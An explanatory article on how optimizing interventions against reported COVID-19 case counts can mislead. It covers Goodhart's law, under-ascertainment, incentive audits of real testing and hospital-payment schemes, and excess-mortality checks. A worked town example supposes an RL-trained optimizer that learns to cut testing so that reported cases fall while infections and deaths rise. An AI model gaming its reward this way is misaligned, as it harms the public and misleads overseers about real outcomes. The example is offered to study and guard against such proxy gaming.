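# Risks of Optimizing Public Health Interventions Against Reported Case Counts

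## What a reported case count measures and how optimizing it can go wrong

Public health interventions against an epidemic include testing programmes, isolation rules, closures of schools and businesses, and vaccination. Governments judge them largely by numbers that their own health systems produce. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the most widely published of these was the reported case count, which is the number of infections that were diagnosed, met the official definition and entered the official record. A ministry with a target, or a computer program trained to recommend policy, optimizes against this count when it chooses whichever interventions reduce it most. This is risky because the count depends both on how many people catch the disease and on how many of them the authorities find, so it can fall while more people get sick.

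### From infection to reported case

Epidemiologists picture surveillance as a pyramid, with every infection in the community at the base and the national record at the tip. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, distinguish two reasons infections are missing from the record. Under-ascertainment occurs when infected people never seek care. Underreporting occurs when people seek care but the agency never learns of their illness, because nobody took a sample, the diagnosis was wrong or nobody filed the report. In their example, 90% of infected people develop symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and 55% of those who seek care end up in the record. About 30% of infections are therefore recorded, so 1,000 reported cases represent roughly 3,400 infections.

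In Toronto in the spring of 2020, an infection had to pass through more steps to be reported, and a much smaller share of infections made it into the count. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* (Desta, Ota and colleagues, 2023) estimates the share that passed each step between March and late May, when only people who met set criteria could get a test. The right-hand column below applies the paper's average shares to 1,000 infections.

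| Step | Share that passes | Infections left |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | | 1,000 |
| Has symptoms | 83% | 834 |
| Meets the testing criteria | 43% | 362 |
| Seeks care | 37% | 132 |
| Gets a test | 70% | 92 |
| Tests positive | 79% | 73 |
| Reaches the public health agency | 80% | 58 |

That works out to about one reported case for every 17 infections. The study's average estimate is 18 infections per reported case, with a plausible range of 12 to 29. The least certain figure is the share of people seeking care who were tested. The team's survey of residents put it near 17%. The researchers thought this was too low for a pandemic, so they used it as the minimum and took 75%, a figure from the 2009 influenza pandemic, as the most likely value. Using the survey figure instead would have given about 70 infections per reported case.

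A positive test counts as a case only if it meets the case definition, which can change. Alvarez, Bielska and colleagues (2023) report in *Limitations of COVID-19 testing and case data for evidence-informed health policy* that China's National Health Commission revised its COVID-19 guidelines at least six times between 22 January and 12 February 2020, and that the daily counts shifted with the definition. Results also take time to reach the agency from the laboratory through one or more data systems, and home test results may never be reported. Counts can also be too high because a person who keeps testing positive can be recorded twice, but Alvarez and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much.

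The whole chain reduces to one line:

C(t) = a(t − d) × I(t − d)

Here C(t) is the number of cases reported in week t, I is the number of new infections, a is the ascertainment rate (the share of infections that become reported cases) and d is the delay in weeks between infection and report. Real delays vary from person to person, so a single d is a simplification. Because the equation multiplies a by I, a fall in cases by half could mean that infections halved, that ascertainment halved, or that each fell by about 30%, and nobody can tell which from C alone.

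This matters mainly because a, the share of infections that are reported, can change over time, as it did in England. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* (Eales, Haw and colleagues, 2023) compared official cases with REACT-1, a survey that sent swabs to a random sample of the population roughly once a month. It estimated that 28% of infections were reported from May to early December 2020, 58% in the first half of 2021 and 34% from September 2021 to March 2022. A thousand reported cases therefore meant about 3,500 infections in the first period, 1,700 in the second and 3,000 in the third. The exact levels depend on assuming that people test positive for 14 days on average and that swabs detect 79% of infections.

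The share of infections reported as cases also varies between places. For the United States, *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* gives a national figure of 22.4% up to January 2021, but state estimates for the spring of 2020 ranged from 3.2% to 39.7%. The state estimates are very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, a reported case in the state with the lowest share represented about twelve times as many infections as one in the state with the highest.

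### Why officials use the count anyway

Officials use case counts mainly because they reflect changes in infection sooner than hospital admissions or deaths do. In England in 2020, Eales and colleagues found that cases, dated by the day of the swab, trailed the survey's measure of infection by about three days, compared with 19 days for hospital admissions and 26 for deaths. The three days exclude the time that laboratories and agencies needed to process a result, so the practical advantage was smaller, but an official who waited for deaths would still have been responding to infection levels from about a month earlier.

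Case counts are also available for local areas. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* describes how the UK government set restrictions for each area based partly on its number of positive laboratory tests over seven days. The REACT-1 survey needed between 95,000 and 175,000 participants per round, and even that many people spread across every district in England leaves few in each. Routine testing already takes place everywhere to help patients and their contacts, so counting the positive results adds little cost.

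In *Better public decisions on COVID-19*, Tonjes, Thyberg and Hewitt (2021) used their own judgement to score the common metrics from 1 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on ten criteria. Positive tests scored 2 for timely data at reasonable cost, against 1 each for hospital admissions and deaths, but their total across all ten criteria was lower, at 20 points against 24 for admissions and 22 for deaths. These scores fit a more general complaint by Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, that people tend to pick the measure that is easy to collect, although what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. Familiarity also favours case counts. Based on interviews with decision makers, *Visual preferences for communicating modelling* advises modellers to build their graphs around quantities the audience already knows, which in France in early 2020 meant cases, admissions and deaths.

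Using case counts as a guide is reasonable because, while testing rules hold steady, a rise in cases usually means a rise in infections. In England, the two series moved closely together within each of the three periods, though least closely in the last.

### Goodhart's law

Problems start when people are rewarded for changing the reported case count. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

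The true outcome is what the public health body exists to improve, such as rates of death and severe illness or years of healthy life. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true outcome. Reported cases are a proxy, and so, strictly speaking, are infections, though infections are much more closely tied to the harm.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy. For case counts, the proxy is reported cases and the discrepancy is undetected infections, which together make up total infections. Lowering the reported count does not by itself limit undetected infections. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome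 depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Large gaps are normal for case counts. In Toronto, more than nine-tenths of infections went undetected.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal once it is optimized, and two of them bear directly on epidemics. The milder one involves no manipulation. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error, so an agency that copies the policies of the ten districts with the lowest counts will copy some districts whose counts are low because they test very little.

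The other is the cobra effect, named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. Here the agent with the incentive changes some other cause of the metric instead of the goal, and that cause was constant or unnoticed when the regulator chose the metric. Ascertainment fits this description well because it looks like a fixed property of the health system until someone with a reason to lower the count also controls the testing budget.

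### Four ways a count can fall

Fewer people may catch the disease. This is the fall everyone wants, and a closure, a vaccine or better ventilation can bring it about.

Fewer infections may come to light. An agency can narrow the criteria for a test, shut test sites or charge a fee, and it can also get there without meaning to. In countries with weak social safety nets, Alvarez and colleagues note, a positive result forced people to stay home without enough money to live on, which gave them a reason not to take the test. A stricter isolation rule with no sick pay can therefore lower the count through both channels at once, by preventing some infections and by hiding others. Overload does the same. Ascertainment in England dropped sharply between December 2021 and March 2022, when the Omicron variant spread and home tests ran short, and Eales and colleagues suggest saturated testing capacity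 as a possible cause. Loosening works in reverse. As Toronto widened its criteria in the spring of 2020, the estimated number of infections behind each reported case fell from 28 to 20 to 14, which would have doubled the count in a perfectly flat epidemic. (Antibody surveys from the same months point the other way, with wide margins of error, so the direction in Toronto is not settled.)

Officials may lower the count by reclassifying cases or reporting them later. *Omicron SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England during February 2022* records that England left reinfections out of its national figures until 31 January 2022 and then began to include them. An agency that made the opposite change would lower its count overnight. Delayed cases are eventually counted, but if infections are doubling every week, one extra week of delay halves the number on today's chart. If the evaluation closes before the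 backlog clears, it misses the late cases. Some governments have deliberately altered or withheld their figures, which calls for an audit of who controls the data.

An intervention may also shift harm to something the count doesn't measure, even when the count is accurate and infections have really fallen. Tonjes and colleagues point out that hospital figures don't show patients with other conditions who lose their beds to COVID-19 patients. A policy that emptied every clinic would cut transmission in waiting rooms, but the missed cancer diagnoses would not appear in any case report. Long closures can likewise prevent infections but reduce schooling and income. Better testing would not reveal these harms, because they are not infections.

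### A town with 10,000 infections a week

A learned optimizer is a system trained to choose or recommend actions that score well on a stated objective. The usual training method for a sequence of decisions is reinforcement learning (RL), which works by trial and error. Each week the system receives an observation, such as last week's cases, tests and admissions, and selects an action, such as closing schools or changing the number of test sites. A reward function then gives the action and its result a numerical score. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the system towards actions that earn more reward. The resulting rule, which maps observations to actions, is called the learned policy. (It is distinct from a government's public policy, which it may inform.) The repetitions take place in a simulator, a computer model of the epidemic, because training can't be repeated over thousands of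 real epidemics.

Suppose a town has 10,000 infections a week and finds 40% of them, so it reports 4,000 cases. The reward function is the negative of the number of reported cases. One available action, a closure, cuts infections by 25%. The other, a cut in testing, halves the share of infections found and raises infections by 10%, because fewer people learn that they should isolate.

| Action | Infections | Ascertainment | Reported cases | Infections nobody found |
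|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Closure | 7,500 | 40% | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Testing cut | 11,000 | 20% | 2,200 | 8,800 |

Training favours the testing cut because it earns the higher reward, even though it leaves the town with 3,500 more infections a week than the closure would. At the infection fatality ratio of 0.67% that Eales and colleagues estimated for England in 2020, each week of these extra infections would lead to about 23 more deaths, most of them almost a month later. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive if the system controls test sites and is scored only on reported cases.

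The 10% rise in infections is an assumption for this example. Alvarez and colleagues say that telling people their results promptly helps prevent further spread, which supports the assumption that infections would rise with less testing but doesn't show by how much. The ranking of the two actions hardly depends on the figure. If the testing cut had no effect on transmission, there would be 2,000 reported cases, still fewer than the 3,000 under the closure. The two actions would tie only if infections rose by 50%, to 15,000.

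The length of the scoring period does matter. If infections shrink by a quarter every week under the closure and grow by a tenth every week after the testing cut, the closure has the lower weekly count by the second week (2,250 against 2,420) and the lower running total by the third. An optimizer scored over a month would therefore choose the closure.

It would score even better by choosing both. Halving ascertainment immediately halves the reported count, and the extra growth of 10% a week takes more than seven weeks to cancel this out, whatever else the town is doing. Over any shorter period, adding test cuts to any other policy, good or bad, improves its score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to quantify this kind of damage.

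The 2023 paper tracks the true reward as training optimizes the proxy more strongly, then subtracts the highest true reward reached along the way from the true reward at the strongest optimization. In the town, if a system first found the closure and then added the testing cut, reported cases in the first week would fall from 3,000 to 1,650, while infections would rise from 7,500 to 8,250.

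## Auditing who can change the count and what they gain

In the town example, the system that earned the reward also controlled the test sites. In a real health service, many people share that control, including ministers, laboratory managers, hospital accountants and patients, and most of them gain or lose something when the case count changes. An incentive audit lists these people and their interests before anyone bases a target or reward function on the count.

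### How to carry out the audit

The auditor starts by listing the steps that turn an infection into a reported case and who can change each one. The list should include people who don't think of themselves as altering a statistic, such as the manager who decides which clinics get swabs. If a learned optimizer will set testing levels, it belongs on the list too.

The audit next records what each person who can change the count gains or loses when it rises and when it falls. Deadlines and thresholds deserve special attention because a small change in the count near one can bring a large gain. The same person may also face opposing incentives. For example, a health minister who wants few cases may have promised many tests, and more tests find more cases.

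Finally, the auditor works out what trace each change would leave. Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, is often useful. When an agency restricts tests to the people most likely to be infected, the number of tests falls and positivity usually rises.

| Who | What they can change | Effect on reported cases | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Criteria for a test | Narrower criteria lower the count | Fewer tests, higher positivity, fewer cases without symptoms |
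| Ministry or laboratory | Sites, kits and staff | Shortage lowers the count | Fewer tests, higher positivity, longer waits |
| National agency | Case definition | Up or down | A jump everywhere on the same day |
| Laboratory or local health office | When it files results | Delay lowers today's count | A longer gap between swab and report, then a catch-up |
| Hospital | Diagnoses and free beds it reports | Small, but it changes the hospital figures | Bunching just past a payment threshold |
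| Person with symptoms | Whether to take a test | Avoidance lowers the count | Often none in the testing data |

Motive and opportunity do not prove that anyone acted. To record manipulation as documented, the auditor needs an order, an email, a request to change old figures, or a pattern in the data that nothing else explains. Without such evidence, the auditor can record only that an incentive existed. Testing can fall and positivity rise because a laboratory ran out of reagents or because a ministry wanted fewer cases, so dates and documents are usually better evidence of the cause than the case curve.

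The distinction between deception and a shortage matters for judging people, but much less for designing a reward. An optimizer in training will find a way of lowering the count that increases its reward, whether or not any official ever used it, and a shortage distorts its training data as much as deception would.

### The British target of 100,000 tests a day

On 2 April 2020, when the United Kingdom was carrying out roughly 10,000 tests a day, the government set a goal of 100,000 a day by the end of the month. It announced a total of 122,347 for 30 April. Chivers (2020), a science writer who had predicted a week earlier that Goodhart's law would apply to the target, pointed out that more than 40,000 of those counted were kits the government had only posted. Without them the total was about 82,000. The daily number dropped straight after the deadline, and by 6 May care homes had used only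 7% of the kits they had been sent.

Norgrove (2020), then chair of the UK Statistics Authority, the statistics regulator, wrote to the health secretary on 11 May that the target needed a definition. It could have meant testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested, which can differ widely. For example, someone might receive a kit on 30 April, return it on 3 May, get an unclear result and take a second test on 5 May. This is one person but two tests. The first test would count towards the 30 April total if kits were counted when posted, but not if results were counted.

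Eligibility also changed one day before the deadline. A reader's response to The BMJ's *Leading statistician slams UK's reporting of swab tests as "travesty of science"* noted that from 29 April any front-line worker in England, including journalists and people who distribute food, could get a test without having symptoms. The reader could find no stated rationale. A medical rationale was possible, since people without symptoms can infect others, but the change also added a large group of people willing to be tested.

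The regulator's second letter, on 2 June, was harsher. Gulf Times' *Ministers misleading public on virus tests* quotes it: "The aim seems to be to show the largest possible number of tests". Norgrove added that the government had no data on how many posted kits people completed.

The health secretary made concessions on definitions in his 27 May reply to the first letter. Hancock (2020) said the next target, 200,000 tests a day by the end of May, would refer to capacity, which officials would measure by asking laboratories each day how many tests they could provide. He also promised a note on methods and a series showing when each new strand of testing was added to the total. This clarified what the number meant, but the figure now depended on the laboratories' own statements, and the target could be met with capacity that no patient used.

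In reply to the second letter, Hancock (2020) wrote on 11 June that officials had set up the programme very quickly, in two months, because the need was urgent. A related defence is that a bold public target forced an expansion in testing that would not otherwise have happened. Chivers called this a reasonable case, and it has some support, since even 82,000 tests was about eight times the level at the start of the month. But we can't tell from this increase how much testing would have grown without the target. Chivers thought a less simplistic set of measures could have driven the growth nearly as well and stayed closer to what people cared about.

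This evidence shows that the test total was inflated and that the regulator objected to it. It is less clear who decided to count posted kits, and whether they did so to meet the deadline. The government's need for more tests put upward pressure on reported cases, because more testing finds more infections.

Counting mailed kits as tests raises the test total but lowers positivity if the analyst divides by that total, because a kit that never comes back can't be positive. Suppose 5,000 results on the last day of April were positive. Positivity would be 6.1% of the 82,000 tests excluding mailed kits, but 4.1% of the announced 122,000, so the infection level would appear a third lower. An auditor who plans to use positivity to check the case count therefore has to audit the test total first.

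Paying providers per test creates a similar problem, because it gives them reason to carry out more tests and to claim for tests that never happened. Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, found in *Abrechnung der pandemiebedingten Erstattungen von Testkosten* (2024) that the country's long-term care insurance had paid out billions of euros without checks when reimbursing testing costs between October 2020 and February 2023. The absence of checks does not show that anyone made false claims.

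### The American guidance of August 2020

Until 24 August 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recommended testing everyone who had been within six feet of an infected person for at least 15 minutes. That day it changed its guidance to say that those without symptoms "do not necessarily need a test", according to Healio's *CDC relaxes COVID-19 testing guidelines for asymptomatic people* (2020). The agency reversed the change on 18 September.

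Suppose a state reports 1,000 cases a day, 300 of them found by testing contacts who feel well. If such advice led half of those contacts to stop taking tests, the state would report 850 cases, although just as many people would be infected. Public health experts raised this kind of concern at the time. *CDC reverses testing guidelines after report of interference* (Ebbs and Flaherty, 2020) describes their alarm at the August text, and ABC7 reports their fear that the data would give an incomplete picture of outbreaks.

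New evidence does not explain the change. The September text justified testing by the importance of spread from people who have no symptoms or have yet to develop them, but Live Science's *CDC reverses controversial coronavirus testing guidelines* notes that the science on this had not changed since August. A shortage of tests would have been an honest reason to put people with symptoms first, but Brett Giroir, the health department official who coordinated testing, said in August that the aim was appropriate testing, not less testing.

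The way the advice was published raised further doubts. ABC7 relays a *New York Times* report that the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department, published the August text without the approval of CDC experts. President Trump had also complained in public that more testing produced more cases, so he clearly saw a higher count as a problem.

The evidence documents a change that would tend to lower the count, made through a reportedly irregular process by an administration with a motive to lower it. It does not prove that anyone wrote the guidance for that purpose. The effect on the national count is also uncertain, because the guidance was only advice and states set their own testing rules. An auditor would measure the effect by comparing the number of tests and the share of cases without symptoms between states that followed the August text and states that ignored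 it.

### Case definitions and the careers of Chinese officials

Most changes to the case definition in early 2020 have an innocent explanation, because nobody yet knew the disease well. China repeatedly revised its definition before any international standard existed. Alvarez and colleagues note that the World Health Organization published no case definition guidelines until 16 April 2020, and that Chinese definitions also varied by place.

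The best-known revision raised the count by more than 13,000 cases in a day. On 12 February 2020, Hubei, the province around Wuhan, began to include patients diagnosed from symptoms and lung scans without a positive laboratory test. Laboratories could not keep up with the number of sick people, so the wider definition made the count more accurate. An optimizer trained on the raw series would nevertheless have treated the jump as a surge in infections, and might have rated Hubei's interventions that week as disastrous. The remedy is to count under both definitions for a few weeks and publish the two series side by side.

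The following day, the Chinese leadership replaced the Communist Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan. Newly appointed officials benefit from recording bad news immediately, because later counts will be compared with the level they inherit. The timing fits that motive, but the shortage of tests was reason enough to change how cases were counted.

China later aimed to eliminate every outbreak, and local officials could lose their posts when one occurred. The party secretary of Ruili, a city on the border with Myanmar, was dismissed in April 2021 after repeated outbreaks. Such penalties encourage officials to prevent infections, but also to avoid finding them. The central government countered the incentive to avoid finding cases by punishing concealment and ordering tests for whole cities, which made a hidden outbreak likely to surface. The dismissals show that officials had a motive to undercount,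 but to show that a particular city falsified its count, an auditor would need evidence about that city, such as laboratory test results it never reported.

Officials' incentive to find cases depends heavily on how the penalty is worded. If they lose their jobs for having cases, each early discovery hurts them. But early discovery protects them if they lose their jobs only when an outbreak has spread for weeks before anyone notices. They then have a reason to look for cases, which pushes the count up towards the real number of infections.

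### German payments for intensive-care beds

Hospital figures matter to this audit because officials use them to check whether a change in cases is real. Germany tied payments to those figures twice, and the second time the payments depended on numbers the hospitals themselves reported.

From 16 March to 30 September 2020, hospitals could claim 50,000 euros for each additional intensive-care bed with a ventilator. The Bundesrechnungshof's follow-up audit, *pandemiebedingten Aufbau von Intensivbetten* (2024), puts the total at 681.2 million euros, enough for 13,624 beds. The auditors could not find this increase in any of the statistics, though it should have been easy to see because it equals more than half of the roughly 24,000 beds available in Germany in April 2021.

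They could not show that it was missing either, because the health ministry had never established how many beds existed on 1 January 2020. The federal government explained in *Die Situation der Intensivbetten im Saarland während der Pandemie* (2021), its answer to a parliamentary question, that hospitals did not have to report their capacity until mid-April 2020, a month after the payments began.

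A funded bed might be missing from the register for several ordinary reasons. The register counted beds that a hospital could staff, and nurses were scarce. The ministry believed that most of the funded beds formed an emergency reserve, which hospitals could activate within seven days. A hospital could also collect the full 50,000 euros for upgrading a simpler intensive-care place that it already had. Only some states demanded invoices, and some hospitals went to court over the demand. The small state of Saarland approved 303 of the 319 beds that its hospitals applied for and refused the rest.

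The government maintained that the scheme had achieved its purpose of ensuring enough intensive-care capacity at all times. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the auditors' question about what the money bought. The documented failure is that the government paid for an increase in beds without first recording how many there were, so nobody could tell which of the claimed beds were real.

*Hospital Capacity Reporting in Germany During COVID-19* (Reif and Schubert, 2023) describes the rules of the second scheme, which ran from 18 November 2020 to 15 June 2021. A hospital received between 360 and 760 euros a day for each additional empty bed compared with 2019, if its county had at least 70 reported cases per 100,000 residents over seven days and fewer than 25% of the county's intensive-care beds were free. The scheme paid out about 7.1 billion euros. Hospitals reported their own free beds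 every day and lost money if they failed to report, but nobody audited the reports for accuracy.

Leaving a few free beds out of a report could bring in a lot of money. In a county with 64 intensive-care beds, 18 of them free, the free share is 28%. If its hospitals leave out three free beds, the reported share falls to 15 of 61, just under 25%, and the county qualifies. A hospital with 100 ordinary beds empty would then receive between 36,000 and 76,000 euros a day. Reporting fewer free beds also makes the epidemic look worse, so this incentive pushed its apparent severity up.

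The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, told the health ministry on 11 January 2021 that it suspected some hospitals of doing this. Autorengruppe Thesenpapiere's *Bundesrechnungshof rechnet nach* (2021), a commentary by health researchers who had criticized the bed statistics, reproduces long passages from the auditors' first report. The institute wrote that it had learned from numerous emails and telephone calls that hospitals were increasingly assigning reporting to their financial control departments. State governments had also asked it to change the number of free beds retroactively, and only for periods that affected the payments. The institute judged that the figures were no longer fit for assessing the situation.

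In February the ministry told the institute to make only corrections it could understand, and to ask for reasons when a request looked odd. The ministry did not inform the states or the advisory board that was supposed to oversee the payments.

DKG (2021), the German hospital federation, called the accusation false and said there was no concrete evidence against any hospital. DIVI (2021), the society of intensive-care doctors that ran the register together with the institute, had no sign of deliberate false reports and said the register agreed with other systems for tracking hospital capacity. Both had an interest in the answer, since the federation represents the hospitals that received the money and the society was defending its own register. The agreement with other systems is still evidence against fraud, at least on a large scale. Saarland told the federal government that it had penalized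 improper reports under the payment scheme, though "improper" may only mean late or incomplete.

Reif and Schubert checked daily reports from 394 counties for signs of misreporting. If hospitals had underreported free beds to qualify, an unusual number of counties should have had slightly less than 25% of their beds free, but this was not the case. They also compared the number of beds that counties reported before and after passing 70 cases per 100,000, when the free-bed condition began to matter, and found no clear drop. One version of the analysis showed the share of free beds falling by about three percentage points after five days, but a method better suited to counties that move in and out of eligibility found no significant change. The results were similar in counties with only one intensive-care hospital, where misreporting would not have required coordination.

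The researchers simulated cheating to check that their method could detect it. In the simulated data, a quarter, a half or three-quarters of counties hid beds whenever hiding up to 30% of them would bring in the money. A jump appeared just below the 25% line, and the drop in reported beds was clear when many counties took part. Hospital managers also told the researchers that staff were too busy for strategic reporting.

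This is good evidence against widespread manipulation but weak evidence against isolated cases. Fewer hospitals had a motive to manipulate figures than the size of the scheme suggests. On average only 21% of a county's beds were free, so many counties qualified honestly. From 17 December the government also waived the free-bed condition wherever reported cases reached 200 per 100,000, and from 15 January it lowered that threshold to 150. There are documented cases of suspicious requests to alter old figures, but no documented distortion large enough to mislead national policy.

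The auditors recommended tying such payments to numbers that the recipients cannot influence, and suggested hospitalization rates and the share of intensive-care patients who have COVID-19. Both are harder to adjust than a count of free beds, because a patient leaves more records than an empty bed. But hospitals still decide whom to admit and test, so these numbers would also need auditing.

### American payments for a COVID-19 diagnosis

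In the United States, the CARES Act of March 2020 raised Medicare's payment for hospital patients with a COVID-19 diagnosis by 20%. Medicare is the public insurance for older people and pays hospitals a set amount for each type of stay. The increase gave hospitals reason to test every patient and to record COVID-19 in doubtful cases. Reif and Schubert cite ample research from before the pandemic showing that hospitals record more serious diagnoses when these pay better.

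For admissions from September 2020, Medicare required a positive laboratory test in the patient's record. This left much less room for doubtful diagnoses, but hospitals still had a reason to test. Testing everyone finds real infections, including in patients admitted for a broken leg, so it raises the number of patients "with COVID-19" even if no more people are ill from it.

The extra payments depended on the hospital's bill, while the national case count relied mainly on results that laboratories sent to health departments. A false diagnosis on a bill would not by itself have created a laboratory result, so the incentive alone doesn't support some critics' conclusion that the payments inflated the count. For each payment, an auditor should therefore check which record triggers it and whether the same record is used to calculate the number in question.

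### Thresholds for closures and travel

Many governments tied restrictions to reported cases per 100,000 residents. Under a German federal law of April 2021, a district with more than 100 cases per 100,000 over seven days, for three days in a row, had to impose a night curfew and close many businesses. In a district of 200,000 people with 208 cases, the local health office could have brought the rate down to the limit by delaying eight reports until the following week.

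Shopkeepers and district politicians therefore gained from a number below 100, while hospitals in the same district gained from one above 70. These pressures act at different levels and on people with different powers, so they do not cancel out. The local health office had some control over when it reported cases, but hospitals had very little.

Reif and Schubert note that eligibility for the hospital payments depended on the case rate as it stood on the day, without later corrections. If a closure rule works the same way, a delayed case may never count towards the threshold. The threshold alone is evidence only of an incentive to delay reports, so an audit would also need to look for the pattern Reif and Schubert looked for in the bed figures, too many districts just on the convenient side of the line, and for a longer gap between swab and report in those districts.

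Travel rules gave countries, especially those that depended on tourism, a reason to report fewer cases. The European Union's common system of October 2020 partly guarded against this by classifying regions by test positivity as well as case rate. It also coloured a region grey, meaning too little information, if the region carried out 300 or fewer weekly tests per 100,000 people. A region that cut testing to get under the case threshold therefore risked higher positivity or a grey label. A region could still lower its positivity by testing many people who were unlikely to be infected, although this would also find some extra cases.

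### People who avoid the test

For someone without sick pay, a positive result can cost more than the illness. Suppose a worker earns $80 a day, has a cough and faces ten days of isolation if the test is positive. If the chance of a positive result is one in four, taking a free test has an expected cost of $200 in lost wages. In 2020 the test brought little medical benefit, because a person with mild symptoms would have received no particular treatment.

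Lost wages are only one reason people go untested. Alvarez and colleagues describe migrants and asylum seekers in France whose fear of police checks added to their isolation during the epidemic. In some countries, tests were expensive and unavailable in the poorest communities, and health services responded so slowly that some people gave up on getting one. More test sites would help with these access problems, but not with fear of the result. Sick pay or a guarantee that the clinic will not share names with the police might help people who are afraid.

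None of this is manipulation, since the people involved are not trying to influence a statistic. Some incentives work in the opposite direction. Workers who need a negative result to travel or enter a workplace will get tested even when they feel well, which increases testing and finds some infections that would have gone unnoticed.

Test avoidance is harder to detect than a change in testing criteria because the people who stay away are often those who expect a positive result. The table starts with a district that tests 1,000 people a week and finds 100 infections, then shows three changes, using made-up but plausible numbers.

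| What changed | Tests | Positive results | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| The agency narrows its criteria | 500 | 80 | 16.0% |
| 40 infected and 40 uninfected people avoid the test | 920 | 60 | 6.5% |
| 40 fewer people are infected and need a test | 960 | 60 | 6.3% |

Narrower testing criteria can be detected because they raise the share of tests that are positive. When people avoid testing, however, the figures look almost the same as when infections really fall, and inspecting laboratories or ministries would reveal nothing wrong. To distinguish avoidance from a real fall, an auditor needs data that do not depend on who comes forward for a test.

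## Comparing the count with deaths and other health outcomes

Registrars record a death whether or not the person was tested, so in countries with good death registration, total deaths can provide an independent check on the case count. The standard measure is excess mortality, which is deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the epidemic.

### How to calculate excess mortality

Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, write the excess in country c and month t as

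δ(c,t) = Y(c,t) − E(c,t)

Y is the number of people who died, taken from the death register. E is the number who would have died without the epidemic. Nobody can observe E, so analysts estimate it from deaths in earlier years and call the estimate the baseline.

The simplest baseline is the average of the previous five years. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, uses one that also allows for a trend. It fits the following equation to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, separately for each country and age group:

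D(t,Y) = α(t) + βY + ε

D is the number of deaths in week t of year Y, α(t) is the usual seasonal level for that week, β is the change from one year to the next, and ε is random variation. Suppose a region's deaths in the first week of April rose steadily from 100 in 2015 to 108 in 2019. The average is 104, but continuing the trend gives 110 for 2020. If 130 people die that week in 2020, the excess is 26 deaths relative to the average and 20 relative to the trend.

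Dividing the excess by the baseline gives the P-score, which is 18% here if the analyst uses the trend. The P-score helps compare countries with different age structures. Msemburi and colleagues give the example of Germany and Iran, which each had about 83 million people in 2019. Almost 2.5 times as many people died in Germany that year because its population is older, so 100,000 excess deaths would be a much larger relative increase in Iran.

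An auditor could use total deaths to check the reported fall in cases in the town with 10,000 infections a week, where a testing cut lowered reported cases by 45% while infections rose by 10%. Before the cut, infections led to about 67 deaths a week. If infections had also fallen by 45%, these deaths would drop to 37 a week about a month later. Because infections rose, they would increase to 74. With another 100 deaths from other causes in a normal week, the auditor would find 174 deaths in total instead of 137. Weekly totals of this size typically vary by about 13 by chance, so the difference of 37 would be clear within a few weeks. In a town a tenth the size, it could take almost three months to become clear.

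Deaths also take time to be registered. Wang, Paulson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that American data take about 20 weeks to become nearly complete, so deaths always seem to be falling in the most recent weeks. They left those weeks out of their analysis. Excess mortality is therefore better for judging a policy months later than for adjusting it every week.

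### Why estimates for the same country differ

For 2020 and 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany and later revised this to 122,000. Msemburi and colleagues traced the error to the baseline. WHO had scaled up the deaths recorded from 2016 to 2018 because it thought registration was incomplete, which made 2019 look like a dip. The baseline model, a flexible curve, extended this dip into 2020 and 2021, so the expected number of deaths was too low and the excess too high. The team went back to the unadjusted data and fitted a straight line. The same correction raised Sweden's estimate from 11,300 to 13,400.

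Other researchers reached very different figures for Germany. Wang and colleagues estimated 203,000 excess deaths, while *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration* found 11,500 fewer deaths than expected. That paper objected to WHO's short run of past data, its flexible curve and its failure to model age groups separately. In its revision, WHO partly accepted the objection to the curve. The revised figure is also fairly close to the 112,000 COVID-19 deaths Germany reported, which makes it more believable than either of the other two estimates.

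Estimates of excess deaths differ unusually widely for Germany, but smaller disagreements are common. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* estimated about 76,100 excess deaths in Spain, while the *Financial Times* estimated 81,300 and two models by *The Economist* gave 86,300 and 89,600.

Combining several baselines doesn't remove the problem. IHME averaged six models and gave more weight to those that had best predicted deaths between March 2019 and February 2020, but a model can predict a single year well by luck. IHME estimated 111,000 excess deaths in Japan, six times the reported COVID-19 deaths, whereas Msemburi and colleagues list Japan among the countries where excess mortality stayed low. *Comparative impact assessment of COVID-19 policy interventions in five South Asian countries* relays the criticism that IHME's figures for Japan and Italy imply that death rates would have fallen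 without COVID-19, contrary to past trends.

The choice of baseline affects the estimated number of excess deaths more than it affects how countries rank. Madden cites a comparison by Levitt and colleagues in which most of the leading measures had correlations above 0.97. But a government is usually judged on its own number, and anyone who picks the baseline afterwards can pick a flattering one. An evaluator should therefore choose the model, the reference years and any excluded weeks before an intervention starts, and also publish the result under at least one alternative baseline.

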